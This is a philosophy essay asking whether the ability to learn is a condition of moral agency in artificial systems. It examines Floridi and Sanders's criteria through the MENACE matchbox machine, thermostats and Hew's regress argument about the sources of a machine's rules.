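# Must a moral agent be able to learn? Adaptability as a condition of moral agency in artificial systems

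## Agents, moral agents and the condition of adaptability

A moral agent is something whose actions can be morally good or evil. Many philosophers add that it must be open to praise or blame. Ordinary adults are the standard example, while on most accounts babies, storms and hammers are not moral agents. A moral patient is something that others can wrong. Since the 1960s, writers on animal and environmental ethics have argued for counting many more things as moral patients, including animals and sometimes whole ecosystems. The range of things counted as moral agents has changed far less, though some have tried to add companies and governments.

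Software gave philosophers a reason to reconsider which things count as agents. Large teams write it, often using parts of uncertain origin, and when it does harm, the harm may not be any one person's doing. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that the software itself can be a moral agent, even without free will, mental states or responsibility. They require that it be interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and that its actions be capable of causing good or evil. By "adaptive" they mean that a system's interactions with the world can change the rules by which it operates, or roughly, that it can learn.

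Adaptability is the puzzling item on that list. Many machines respond to their surroundings and operate on their own, but hardly anyone thinks of them as doing right or wrong. If learning makes the difference, we should be able to explain why.

### Levels, states and rules

A level of abstraction is a set of observable features that someone uses to describe a system. For example, the people who live in a house see the temperature on the thermostat's display and whether the heating is on, while an engineer who takes the cover off sees voltages and a stored program. Both levels are valid, but a description that is true at one may be false at the other.

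Floridi and Sanders argue that something is an agent only relative to a level of abstraction. They do not think the choice of level is arbitrary, because people choose a level for a purpose. Floridi (2013), restating the argument in *The Ethics of Information*, accepts that this purpose needs defending.

At the household's level, the thermostat has a state, such as "heating off, day mode", and a transition rule that determines its next state from its present state and input. For example, if the thermostat is in day mode and the room is below 19 degrees, the heating switches on. If *s* is the state, *i* the input and *T* the rule, the next state is *T*(*s*, *i*). All three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions can be expressed in this notation.

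Interactivity means that the system and its environment can act on each other. The thermostat reads the temperature of the room and warms it.

Autonomy means that the system can change state without a direct outside stimulus, so some of its transitions take no input. The thermostat is autonomous in this sense if an internal clock puts it into night mode at eleven, and so is a pendulum. This is a very thin sense of autonomy and has little to do with self-government as moral philosophers usually understand it.

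Adaptability means that interactions can change the rule *T*. Suppose the household turns the heating down at nine several evenings in a row, and the thermostat then begins to do so on its own. The same state and the same reading now lead to a different result, because a new rule, *T*′, has replaced *T*.

It is easy to attribute adaptability to a machine that has not shown it. Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back*, which criticises the framework, illustrates all three conditions with a self-driving car that receives information about an obstacle and changes its route without informing the driver. As described, the car has a new input, but its rule for finding the quickest route may be unchanged, in which case it has changed its behaviour without showing adaptability. Whether a machine counts as adaptable also depends on the level of abstraction. An engineer who counts the thermostat's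 stored schedule as part of its state will see an update of state where the household sees a new rule. Floridi makes the same point about MENACE, a matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses.

### Minimal agents

Floridi first describes an agent as any system, situated in an environment, that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power. This description is too broad because it includes earthquakes, which can hardly count as agents, so he restores the three conditions it leaves out: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. To show what each condition contributes, he goes through the possible combinations, judging every example by what a video camera would record in thirty seconds.

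| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Floridi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | rock |
| no | no | yes | none given |
| no | yes | no | pendulum |
| no | yes | yes | solar system |
| yes | no | no | postbox, mill |
| yes | no | yes | thermostat |
| yes | yes | no | juggernaut |
| yes | yes | yes | Alice, a human being |

Single entries in this table are weak evidence on their own. The thermostat counts as adaptable here, but a few pages later Floridi describes a hospital thermostat, which monitors patients as well as the air, as neither autonomous nor adaptive. The different levels of abstraction may justify the discrepancy, but it is hard to see how thirty seconds of film could show any thermostat learning.

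The juggernaut, a huge vehicle that carries a statue of Vishnu in procession, is the entry that bears on moral agency, because devotees supposedly threw themselves under its wheels. Floridi classes it as interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Here, "minimal agent" means a system of this kind, one that is interactive and autonomous but cannot change its decision rules through experience. The term is not Floridi's, and in his framework a juggernaut is not an agent.

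*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) presents Floridi and Sanders's conditions alongside the "minimal agency" that Barandiaran and colleagues defined in 2009. Minimal agency requires a distinct individual that initiates its own interactions and follows goals or norms, but it does not require learning. Floridi and Sanders do not require goals.

### The hospital case

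So far nothing has been said about morality. To get from agents to moral agents, Floridi adds one short definition. An action is "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. (In the 2013 version he explains good and evil through what he calls metaphysical entropy, roughly the impoverishment or destruction of things that exist. The argument about machines does not depend on it.)

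In Floridi's test case, a hospital security camera shows two entities, H and W. Each detects a patient in a bed and records facts about her health. Each also makes flexible decisions that change the room's temperature, and revises its procedures according to which treatments succeeded and which failed. H then kills the patient, whereas W cures her. One is a human and the other is an artificial agent, but Floridi does not tell the reader which is which. He compares the set-up to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person through a typed conversation.

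Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil.
2. A system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptive at the chosen level of abstraction is an agent at that level.
3. At the camera's level, H and W are both interactive, autonomous and adaptive.
4. H's killing of the patient causes moral evil, and W's curing of her causes moral good.
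5. Therefore H and W are both moral agents.
6. One of them is artificial, and nothing observable at this level shows which.
7. Therefore some artificial systems are moral agents, unless the camera's level leaves out something that moral agency requires.

Most opponents go for the proviso in step 7. They name something missing, such as goals, intentions, freedom or responsibility.

Floridi's most interesting discussion of adaptability is in his defence of step 3. He writes that H and W "were not simply following orders or predetermined instructions". Both could change the "general heuristics" that led to their decisions, and he asks the reader to assume that both had done so. A decision heuristic is a general rule or disposition for choosing among actions. H might have spared this one patient because of a new reading without changing the heuristic. Floridi has in mind the ability to come to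 treat patients of that kind differently.

Strictly, though, adaptability enters the argument at step 2, as a condition of being an agent at all. Moral agency adds only the capacity for morally charged action. A machine that is interactive, autonomous and able to kill a patient, but unable to learn, is therefore not an agent, and so not a moral agent. If it were adaptable, it would be a moral agent. The learning criterion, the claim that adaptability is the essential further condition that separates moral agents from minimal agents, does therefore follow, but only from the definitions. Steps 1 and 2 give no *moral* reason why learning should matter, and Floridi and Sanders may have wanted adaptability only to keep pendulums and postboxes out of the class of agents.

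A moral reason for requiring adaptability has to rest on the remark about orders. The argument would be that a system that merely follows instructions passes on somebody else's decision, while one that has revised its own heuristics is to some degree deciding for itself. This is an interpretation, since Floridi never sets it out as an argument, but he writes as if he believed something close to it. He answers the objection that machines are not free by saying that they could have chosen differently "because they are interactive, informed, autonomous, and adaptive". Later he writes that artificial agents have enough of the three properties "to qualify fairly as moral agents".

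The hospital case alone cannot show that a moral agent must be able to learn. One of H and W is human and the other artificial, but they match in everything the camera can see, including adaptability. Comparing them may persuade someone that being human is not what counts. To test whether learning counts, the ward would also need an agent that kills or cures by rules it cannot change. Floridi's closest example is the juggernaut, which is a poor control because, besides being unable to learn, it has no information about the people in front of it and makes no decisions.

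Later writers have treated the three conditions either as criteria for moral agency or as criteria for agency in general. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter critical of the whole approach, treats the level that includes them as Floridi and Sanders's "moral level of abstraction". Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, classes their account among the "highly revisionary" ones that offer new and more inclusive criteria for moral agency. Figà-Talamanca, by contrast, discusses the conditions as a test of whether a machine is an agent at all, and *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists them for the same purpose.

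The clearest example of the narrower use comes from Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They adopt interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria for *basic* agency, and add goal-directedness, which Floridi had deliberately left out. Their model of a basic agent is a bacterium that keeps adjusting its course to survive, and they doubt that the AI systems of their day have even this much agency. They rank autonomous agency above basic agency, because it involves setting one's own goals and reflecting critically on one's values. On the standard view they describe, moral agency requires rational deliberation and a grasp of moral requirements.

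One of their examples, a bear that takes food from campers, shows how the two frameworks differ. The bear acts with a purpose and responds to its surroundings, but it deserves no blame for stealing, and on the standard view it is not a moral agent. Under Floridi's definitions it is one, because it interacts, moves of its own accord, learns where campers keep their food, and can do harm.

### Accountability without blame

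Floridi would say that the bear's innocence is irrelevant. He grants that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be ridiculous ("You do not scold your iPhone apps"), and he considers the objection from responsibility the only strong one. He answers it by distinguishing accountability from responsibility, which discussions of moral agency usually conflate. An agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action. It is responsible if it is also a fitting target of praise or blame, which requires the right intentions, so an agent can be accountable without being responsible.

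The word "accountable" can be misleading. Semler notes that the philosopher Gary Watson uses it to mean answerable to others, which is close to what Floridi denies of machines.

Floridi gives the example of a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person and helps to save a life. Its owner and the rescued person praise it warmly, but for the dog it is a game. Nobody seriously holds the dog responsible for the rescue, yet Floridi argues that people rightly identify it as the source of a morally good action, and hence as a moral agent. Another example is Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying not to, and married his mother without meaning to. He alone was the source of the evil, but he is not to blame because he had done his best to avoid it. Floridi calls him "a moral agent without responsibility".

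If these descriptions are right, the fact that nobody blames software does not rule it out as a moral agent. Ruling it out on that ground assumes that all moral appraisal is about assigning blame, which Floridi calls a juridical fallacy. Parents correct small children well before the children can fairly be blamed. Engineers can likewise trace a harm to a program and rebuild the program without blaming it.

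Such appraisal can even be numerical. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the observable features of a system, and call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The measure might be the distance between patients' actual and desired well-being for the hospital thermostat, or the percentage of misfiled messages for an email filter. Human beings still decide how much error to tolerate. But the same measure would apply equally well to a filter with fixed rules and one that learns, so it gives no reason to think that learning matters.

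The examples support Floridi's case to different degrees. Oedipus is an adult whom others could fairly blame for many things, but ignorance excuses him on this occasion. His story shows that someone can be the source of an evil without being at fault. To show that something that could *never* be at fault can be a moral agent, Floridi needs the dog. A critic can answer that the dog brought about something good without doing anything morally good, as a lucky gust of wind might. Appealing to re-engineering does not settle the disagreement, because Floridi himself compares it to raising a river's banks against floods, and nobody counts a river as a moral agent. The child, the dog and Oedipus can also all learn, so none of them tests what adaptability contributes.

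The distinction does show that people may be arguing about different things. Semler also defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, a wording Floridi could accept, but then explains that such a source can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible. Learning might be enough for agency in Floridi's sense but not nearly enough in hers.

### Three versions of the learning criterion

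The claim that learning is what makes an agent a moral agent can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

According to the necessity version, only things that can learn are moral agents. A single convincing example of a moral agent with fixed decision rules would refute it. Learning machines that are not moral agents are consistent with it, since it does not imply that everything that can learn is a moral agent.

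On the sufficiency version, the ability to learn is enough to make a minimal agent a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. A learning machine that meets this description but is not a moral agent would therefore be a counterexample. One candidate is an email filter that learns its user's preferences and then discards an important letter, but Floridi accepts such filters as moral agents. The oddity of that result gives a critic some reason to reject it, but the critic needs further argument to show that Floridi is wrong.

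Floridi and Sanders's definitions commit them to both the necessity and sufficiency versions. The evidential version, which is not theirs, is more modest. It holds that some other capacity makes something a moral agent, perhaps the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act differently when those reasons differ, and that learning matters because things with that capacity usually learn. A machine might then learn without having the capacity, or have it while its rules stayed fixed. The necessity and sufficiency versions would both be false, but checking whether a machine could learn would still help an investigator judge whether it was a moral agent.

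## When a change of state counts as a change of rule

All three versions of the learning criterion depend on an observer being able to tell whether a system has changed its rule or only its state. Floridi and Sanders's main illustration is a machine so simple that a reader can follow every change inside it, yet it is still hard to say whether the machine changes its rule.

### The matchbox machine

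Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, used matchboxes and coloured beads to build MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. It always moves first and has one box for every position in which it may have to choose a move. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) counted 287 such positions, treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same. *MENACE* (2015), a blog post with a playable copy of the machine, gives the number of boxes as 304.

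The colour of each bead in a box stands for a square MENACE could take. A human operator picks out the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it so that a V-shaped partition catches one bead, whose colour determines the move. When the game ends, the operator adjusts every box used. After a loss, the operator removes the bead drawn from each box. After a draw, the operator puts the bead back and adds one more of the same colour, and after a win adds three more.

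Michie's opening box holds four beads for each of three moves: a corner (A), a side (B) and the centre (C). Each move starts with a probability of 4/12. If MENACE opens with A and loses, the operator removes one A bead, and the probability of A falls to 3/11, or about 27%. If MENACE then opens the next game with B and wins, the operator adds three B beads, and the probability of B rises from 4/11 to 7/14, or 50%. The probability of A drops again, to 3/14, even though MENACE did not play A in that game.

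Boxes for later positions start with fewer beads of each colour: four at the first move of the game, three at the third, two at the fifth and one at the seventh. A single loss can therefore eliminate a late move but only makes an opening move somewhat less likely. Michie wanted this because a late choice has probably contributed more to the result than an early one.

Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. Martin Gardner reports in his column *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (1962) that after twenty games the machine had given up every opening except the corner and was drawing consistently. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound moves, which worked until MENACE learned to answer them. He withdrew after losing eight games out of ten.

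The tournament had no control, such as a second machine with fixed beads playing the same opponent, and MENACE's only opponent kept changing how he played. Michie's computer version allowed better comparisons because it played both sides, at about a game a second, and he could turn learning on or off for each. The opening player had an advantage of about two to one when both sides played at random. With learning on for both, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games.

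The program learned less well against a random opponent and did not become infallible in either of two runs. Michie blamed reinforcements so strong that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions". Floridi's statement that MENACE eventually cannot lose is therefore too strong as a general claim about this kind of learning, although the program multiplied the odds of each move, whereas the matchbox machine adds and removes beads.

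### Three descriptions of one machine

Floridi describes MENACE at three levels of abstraction. It is interactive and autonomous at all of them, but adaptable at only one.

| Level | What the observer can see | How MENACE appears to choose | Adaptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game | The moves and the result | Unpredictably | No |
| Tournament | The moves and results of many games | With odds that shift over time | Yes |
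| Whole mechanism | The games, the beads and the operator's instructions | By one fixed procedure | No |

The opening box shows why the last two rows differ. Someone who watches only the games will see MENACE open with B more often, and may reasonably conclude that its opening rule has changed. But an observer who can also see inside the boxes knows that MENACE still opens by drawing a bead at random, as it always has. The number of B beads has changed, but at this level the beads are part of the machine's state.

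The length of the observation also matters. Michie's tournament took about sixteen hours, or more than four minutes a game, so the thirty seconds of film behind Floridi's table of examples would show MENACE making a move or two but not learning. It would not show Alice, the table's human being, learning either. Floridi insists that observers judge a property only by what they can observe at the chosen level. Alice should not count as adaptable by that standard, but she does because we already know that people learn.

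Floridi's treatment of MENACE is also hard to reconcile with his own definition. In a note to the definition, he writes that if a system's transition rules are part of its internal state, and visible at the chosen level, then adaptability "may follow from the other two conditions". With the boxes open, MENACE seems to fit this description exactly, because the beads are part of its state, they determine the odds of its moves, and anyone can see them. Yet he concludes that MENACE is not adaptable at this level, on the grounds that its rule is a consequence of its visible state.

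He hedges with the word "may" but gives no principle for telling the two cases apart. If "the rule" means the odds in each box, MENACE's rule changes and the observer can see it change, but if it means the operator's instructions for drawing and adjusting beads, the rule never changes.

### How to redescribe any learner as a non-learner

The problem is not peculiar to matchboxes. Let *s* be a learner's state, *x* its input and *p* the parameters of its rule, meaning the quantities that fix how it responds. Two equations describe what happens at each step:

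*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *x*; *p*)

*p*′ = *g*(*p*, *s*, *x*)

The function *f* gives the next state, and *g* gives the next parameters. In MENACE, *s* is the position on the board together with a record of the boxes and beads used so far, *x* is the opponent's move, and *p* is the number of beads of each colour in each box. The function *f* draws a bead and makes the move. Because the draw is random, *f* strictly gives the probability of each next state. The function *g* does not change *p* until the game ends, then removes one bead or adds one or three in each box used.

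Now treat the pair (*s*, *p*) as a single, larger state *z*. One function governs it:

*F*(*z*, *x*) = (*f*(*s*, *x*; *p*), *g*(*p*, *s*, *x*))

*F* never changes, so the same *z* with the same *x* always gives the same result, or the same odds of each result. The construction doesn't depend on beads, so it works for any learner whose learning follows a rule. No such system is adaptable at the level where *z* is the state.

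Researchers in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and organisms, had already faced this problem. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* traces the term to a 1954 paper by Farley and Clark, and reports that early writers in the field defined such a system as one that changes its basic structure through experience. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), W. Ross Ashby denied that any machine or organism could do this by itself. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* explains that by a system's organisation he meant the rule that takes its present states into its future ones. If the system's own state determines how that rule will change, then one larger rule has been in force all along, and only something outside the system could change it.

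The redescription also works in the other direction, as Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as a function from its history so far to the probabilities of its possible next actions. Any such agent behaves exactly as if it were switching between the members of a set of other agents as its history unfolds. They call such a set a basis, and every agent has infinitely many. Abel and colleagues take this switching to be how learning shows in behaviour.

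The paper's definition of a continual learner is so permissive that an ordinary thermostat can meet it. The thermostat's rule of heating below 19 degrees never changes, but it behaves exactly like something that switches between "always heat" and "never heat" according to the latest reading. As long as the room can always become warm or cold again, the thermostat never settles on either of those rules, so it is a continual learner relative to the basis they form.

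If a learner can be described as a non-learner and a thermostat as a continual learner, then changing one's rule cannot by itself separate moral agents from minimal ones. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion about agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that people must agree which changes in behaviour count before they can say whether a system is adaptive, and they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They leave open how people should decide which changes count.

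The same argument applies to people. A complete description of a nurse's brain would include the strength of every connection between neurons and the laws by which those strengths change. Under that description, a nurse who learned from one patient's death to check for allergies would have moved from one state to another while the laws stayed the same. Floridi takes no position on whether science could ever describe a person in this way. But if it could, and if opening the boxes is enough to make MENACE unadaptable, then the nurse would be unadaptable too. People's unpredictability would not change this, because MENACE is also unpredictable and *F* can accommodate chance.

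Floridi could accept this result and say that the nurse is an agent at the level where we ordinarily describe people but not at the level of a complete brain description, just as MENACE is an agent only at the tournament level. That treats people and machines alike, but he would still need a reason to use the ordinary level for moral questions.

### Grounds for keeping the rule apart from the state

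Floridi accepts many levels but argues that they can be ranked, since some descriptions are more informative than others, explain more or fit the data better. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, quotes this defence and applies the framework to an email filter. The filter is an agent when its algorithm is hidden, because it takes in mail, sorts it without supervision and learns what its user wants, but when the algorithm is visible it only follows a set of rules and is not adaptable. Floridi associates the hidden version with commercial software, whose users cannot read the code, and the visible one with open-source software.

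Strangely, this means that if two companies sold identical filters and only one published its code, that company's filter would no longer be an agent to customers who read the code. Yet reading the code is also about the best way to find out that a filter learns, because the code contains the procedure for updating it.

Ranking levels by how informative they are does not help Floridi either. Someone who can count MENACE's beads will predict its next move better than someone who has only watched it play, so the best level for prediction is the one at which he says MENACE does not adapt.

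He could avoid these consequences by separating being able to see *p* from merging it with *s*, which his account of MENACE treats as the same thing. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) kept the two apart in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They distinguished a user's view of an artificial agent from its designer's view, and examined whether the table that controls the agent is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. A designer can read every entry in such a table and still ask whether the agent can change it.

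This approach needs a reason for putting some quantities in *p* and others in *s*. Abel and colleagues offered one for designed machines in their 2023 paper. A designer chooses a range of possible behaviours, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's weights (the numbers that fix how it turns input into output). The designer also chooses a procedure that moves from one setting to another in response to experience. Limits on memory and computing power constrain both choices, so in practice the division is not arbitrary. This argument is persuasive for neural networks, but it does not apply to bears or nurses, because nobody designed them.

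A more general way to draw the line is to put in *p* whatever persists from one task to the next and is set by feedback. When a game of noughts and crosses ends, the operator clears the board but leaves the beads in their boxes, and the number of beads in each box depends on how MENACE's earlier moves turned out. So the beads belong in *p* and the position on the board in *s*.

The same line separates two versions of Floridi's hospital thermostat, which he says would become an agent if it could regulate its own criteria. Suppose the thermostat warms a room to 21 degrees because the patient is shivering. If the manufacturer programmed it to do so, it has only received a new input. Now suppose it has tried several temperatures over some months and starts at 21 with every new patient because earlier patients recovered fastest at that temperature. This second thermostat has changed its rule,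 because the starting temperature stays at 21 after a patient goes home and that patient's readings no longer matter.

One can also judge adaptability by behaviour alone. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) counts a system as adapting only if it can modify its behaviour when the relationship between its actions and their outcomes changes, and it says thermostats cannot. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the signal for heating turned on the cooling, an ordinary thermostat would keep making a cold room colder. A thermostat that learned from results would eventually send the opposite signal. MENACE would pass a similar test, because its odds would shift if the operator began rewarding defeats. But a thermostat could also pass without learning anything, if its manufacturer foresaw crossed wires and built in an instruction to reverse the signal.

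A more direct test is to interfere with *p*. Suppose that after many games MENACE opens with B half the time. If we put four beads of each colour back in the opening box, change nothing else, and B falls back to a third of the openings, then the change in play was due to the beads. If we then restore the trained beads and clear the board, MENACE should again open with B half the time. Finally, if we stop adjusting the beads after each game, MENACE should stop improving. Michie could do this last step in his computer version by setting a player to be a non-learner. For an email filter, restoring the original settings should bring back its original mistakes, but emptying the inbox should not.

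These interventions show that *s* and *p* behave differently when someone interferes with them, however the machine is described. They do not refute the formal argument, since anyone can still write *s* and *p* as one state. The investigator also needs some idea of what to reset, which is easy with beads and very hard with a brain. A reversal is not enough to show that a system had learned, because mending a bent part would also restore its earlier behaviour.

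It therefore seems reasonable to keep the idea of adaptability but define it more strictly than Floridi and Sanders do in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, which requires only an ability to change the transition rules. The change should also last beyond the current task and depend on how the system's earlier actions turned out. Under this stricter definition, MENACE and the nurse still count as learners even when they are described completely.

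### Memory, wear, reprogramming and evolution

Many other processes change how a system behaves. The added requirements exclude most of them, but each kind of change includes cases that are hard to classify.

Updating a memory usually means storing a fact for a fixed rule to use. A thermostat that records last night's lowest temperature, for example, has not learned anything in the relevant sense. An email filter's list of blocked senders is harder to classify. When the user marks a message as junk, the filter adds the sender's address to the list and discards all later mail from it. The change lasts, and it happened because the filter had let through a message it should have stopped. The redescription argument, on which the rule "discard mail from listed addresses" has stayed the same, would count equally against MENACE.

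The reach of a change is a better guide to whether the rule has changed. Blocking one address affects one sender, whereas giving a phrase more weight as a sign of spam changes how the filter treats mail from anyone who uses it, including new senders. The "general heuristics" in Floridi's hospital case also have this wider reach. But reach is a matter of degree, since a user can block a whole company's addresses at once.

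By this measure MENACE is a borderline case. The beads in each box affect only one position and its rotations and reflections, and MENACE applies nothing it learns there to other positions, however similar. It learns a few hundred separate responses but no general strategy. Gardner called it a legitimate learning machine "of an extremely simple sort", and contrasted it with Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which could review its past games and modify its strategy. Floridi treats the way MENACE adapts as representative of machine learning in general. It is representative in that results drive its changes, but each change affects so few positions that MENACE is closer to the list of blocked senders than to the filter that has learned to flag a phrase.

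Wear and damage can permanently change a system's responses without any feedback. A thermostat's sensor may drift by two degrees over the years, partly because of heat the thermostat has produced, and it will then respond differently to the same room temperature. This satisfies the bare definition, because interaction has changed the rule, but it is not learning, because the sensor would have drifted the same way whether the household was comfortable or freezing.

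SmartPaint, one of Floridi's examples, is a less clear case. It is a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath, so that engineers know where to make repairs. Floridi counts the paint as an agent at a level that includes data about the structure, because the paint "adapts its state" to those data. But a change of state is not enough on his own definition. Although the change is useful and may last, it does not seem to be learning, because whether the paint's earlier warnings were right has no influence on how it responds to the next vibration.

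In reprogramming, somebody else changes the rule. A technician who installs new software in a thermostat gives it a new rule, which need not depend on the thermostat's own experience. MENACE is again the hard case, because it never moves a bead by itself. It learns if the machine includes the operator's instructions and someone to carry them out, but if the machine is only the boxes, a person reprograms it after every game.

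Abel and colleagues point out that almost any agent has several plausible boundaries of this kind. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. MENACE's boundary can reasonably include the operator, who only follows fixed instructions. Michie showed that a computer can do the same job. If the operator started adding beads for moves that looked elegant, the changes would reflect the operator's taste rather than MENACE's results, so "reprogramming" would be a better word for them.

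Michie did reprogram the computer version in one respect, making the value of each result depend on the average of past results. A draw was then rewarded if the program had usually been losing and punished if it had usually been winning. In the notation above, Michie changed *g*, the procedure for learning, while the program's games kept changing *p*. A system can therefore learn at one level while being reprogrammed at another.

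Evolution changes a population by replacing its members. Bacteria may become resistant to a drug over many generations because the susceptible ones die and the resistant ones multiply. The lineage can adapt in this way even if each bacterium keeps the rule it began with.

Ashby's homeostat, a machine that kept a few essential variables within safe limits, did something similar within a single individual. When conditions pushed a variable out of range, a higher level of the machine reset the connections of the lower level at random. If the new connections worked, the machine kept them. The introduction to a reprint of *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares these resets to mutations. Even so, the homeostat has a good claim to have learned, because the same machine survived the change, its own failure triggered the search, and it kept the connections that worked.

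## Whether learning makes a machine's rules its own

A thermostat with a fixed schedule heats a room at the times its manufacturer chose. MENACE, by contrast, learned to favor corner openings by playing, without anyone telling it to. In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing compared a machine that had altered its instructions beyond recognition to a pupil who has learned much from his teacher and added much more by his own work.

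This is the moral reason for the learning criterion that Floridi's remark about orders hinted at. In steps, the argument is:

1. A machine with fixed rules only carries out its maker's decisions.
2. A machine that changes its rules through experience acts on rules of its own.
3. Something is a moral agent only if it acts on its own account and does not merely carry out somebody else's decisions.
4. Therefore a machine with fixed rules is not a moral agent, and a machine that learns may be one.

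If the argument works, it supports the necessity version of the criterion but not the sufficiency version, because moral agency may require more than acting on one's own account. Obedient people are not counterexamples to step 3. A soldier who carries out an order has still decided to obey, and he decided by standards that the officer did not install in him. Steps 1 and 2 are more doubtful than step 3.

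### Rules that never change

Grodzinsky and colleagues defend a view close to step 1. They argue that if nothing can modify an artificial agent's table of rules, the agent differs from a human being from the designer's point of view. They conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014), Patrick Hew traces their conclusion to the assertion that a system is not a moral agent if we can explicitly ascribe its behaviour to its designer.

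It is easier to accept that a designer has decided what a thermostat will do than that a programmer has decided what her chess program will play. She may lose to the program and be unable to predict its moves. Still, she chose the method by which it selects them, and someone who adopts a general policy has in a sense decided the cases it covers, including those she never imagined.

A more serious difficulty is that fixed rules need not come from a maker. A bacterium may swim towards food by a rule it will never change, yet it carries out nobody's decision. An engineer could also fill a machine's unmodifiable table of rules by tossing coins. She would then have decided to build the machine, but not what it should do in any particular state. The thermostat's behaviour is the manufacturer's doing because its rules came from the manufacturer, not because they never change.

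Looking at the machine from the designer's side also leaves open why authorship should matter morally, even if a table shows who wrote each entry. According to Hew, Johnson and Miller (2008) observed in *Un-making artificial moral agents* that Floridi and Sanders would have to establish a level of abstraction that defines what being moral is. The same demand applies to critics of Floridi and Sanders.

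### Rules that experience changes

Step 2 makes learning important to the argument. Grodzinsky and colleagues test this step by considering an agent that has a fully modifiable table and is capable of what they call "learning\*" and "intentionality\*". They argue that even if such an agent met all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer would retain strong moral responsibility.

That may well be true, but it does not refute step 2. A parent who raises a child to steal is partly responsible for the thefts, and the grown child is still a moral agent. So a critic needs more than the designer's share of the blame to show that a learning machine does not act on its own account.

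Some writers settle by definition whether training differs morally from programming, although that is the question at issue in step 2. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the behaviour of artificial systems as derived from "programmed or trained objectives", treats both kinds alike, and assigns responsibility to the people who design the systems and delegate tasks to them.

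Michie chose how MENACE would learn, but the beads in its boxes after two hundred games also depended on its opponent's play. A different opponent would have produced a different machine, so the learned rule is not simply its maker's decision.

The rule may still not be MENACE's own. If the user of an email filter marks every message from a woman as junk, the filter will learn to discard women's messages. Its manufacturer never intended this, but the prejudice is the user's. Learning has only made the user, rather than the manufacturer, the source of the rule. The hospital thermostat that learned to start at 21 degrees is a better candidate for having a rule of its own, since nobody decided how quickly patients would recover at each temperature, although somebody did decide that it should learn from recoveries.

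### Hew's regress

Hew turns that last observation into a general test. By a moral agent he means something worthy of praise or blame for what it does, which is more than Floridi requires. He starts from a mousetrap, which follows the rule that it springs when the pressure on its trigger passes a threshold. People supplied that rule, so they hold all the responsibility for what the mousetrap does.

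To extend this to more complicated machines, Hew asks where their rules came from:

1. Take a system *S* and list everything that supplied its rules. Call any such supplier *S*′.
2. For each *S*′, list everything that supplied *its* rules, and call any such supplier *S*″.
3. Continue in this way, so that every choice of suppliers produces a chain: *S*, *S*′, *S*″ and so on.
4. If every chain reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human being outside the systems already in it, *S* is not a moral agent, and those human beings are responsible for it.

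If even one chain never reaches an outside human, the test does not rule out moral agency. But this does not establish moral agency, because Hew offers only a ground for denying it.

Hew argues that ordinary machine learning does not make a machine's rules its own. A learning program supplied the thermostat's rule of starting at 21 degrees, but a programmer supplied the learning program, which stays as the programmer left it. Hew therefore divides any such machine into two parts, one with a table that changes and one with a fixed table that makes the changes. He argues that if a machine with a fixed table is not a moral agent, then neither is the pair.

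Adding further layers of learning does not make the rules the machine's own. If an engineer writes a second program to adjust how the first one learns, the second program is still fixed. Hew finds the same problem in evolutionary computing, where a program breeds and selects candidate solutions by rules that a programmer specified.

Hew needs "supplier" to mean the mechanism that writes a rule, not everything that influences what it writes. This excludes experience, even though the figure of 21 degrees came partly from patients' recoveries, which do not trace back to a programmer. If the world counted as a supplier whenever it affected a rule, a worn thermostat would also pass the test because its sensor had drifted.

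### A loop of rewriting

On Hew's account, a machine could avoid this problem if the chain of sources for its rules ran in a circle. For example, two programs, A and B, might each be able to rewrite the whole of the other. A's rules would then come from B and B's from A, so tracing their source would never lead to a human being. Hew claimed only that such a system lay beyond foreseeable technology, not that it was impossible. He thought neural networks might offer a route if their units came to set one another's rules, but not if people fixed the weights by training. Systems that rewrite some of their own code now exist, but how many of them close the loop completely is a separate question from whether closing it would matter.

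There is reason to doubt that two programs, A and B, would make their rules their own by rewriting each other. Somebody had to write the first version of A. That version wrote a version of B, which wrote a second version of A, and so on. Listed in order of time, the versions form a chain that starts with a person. They form a loop only if A counts as the same system before and after B rewrites it.

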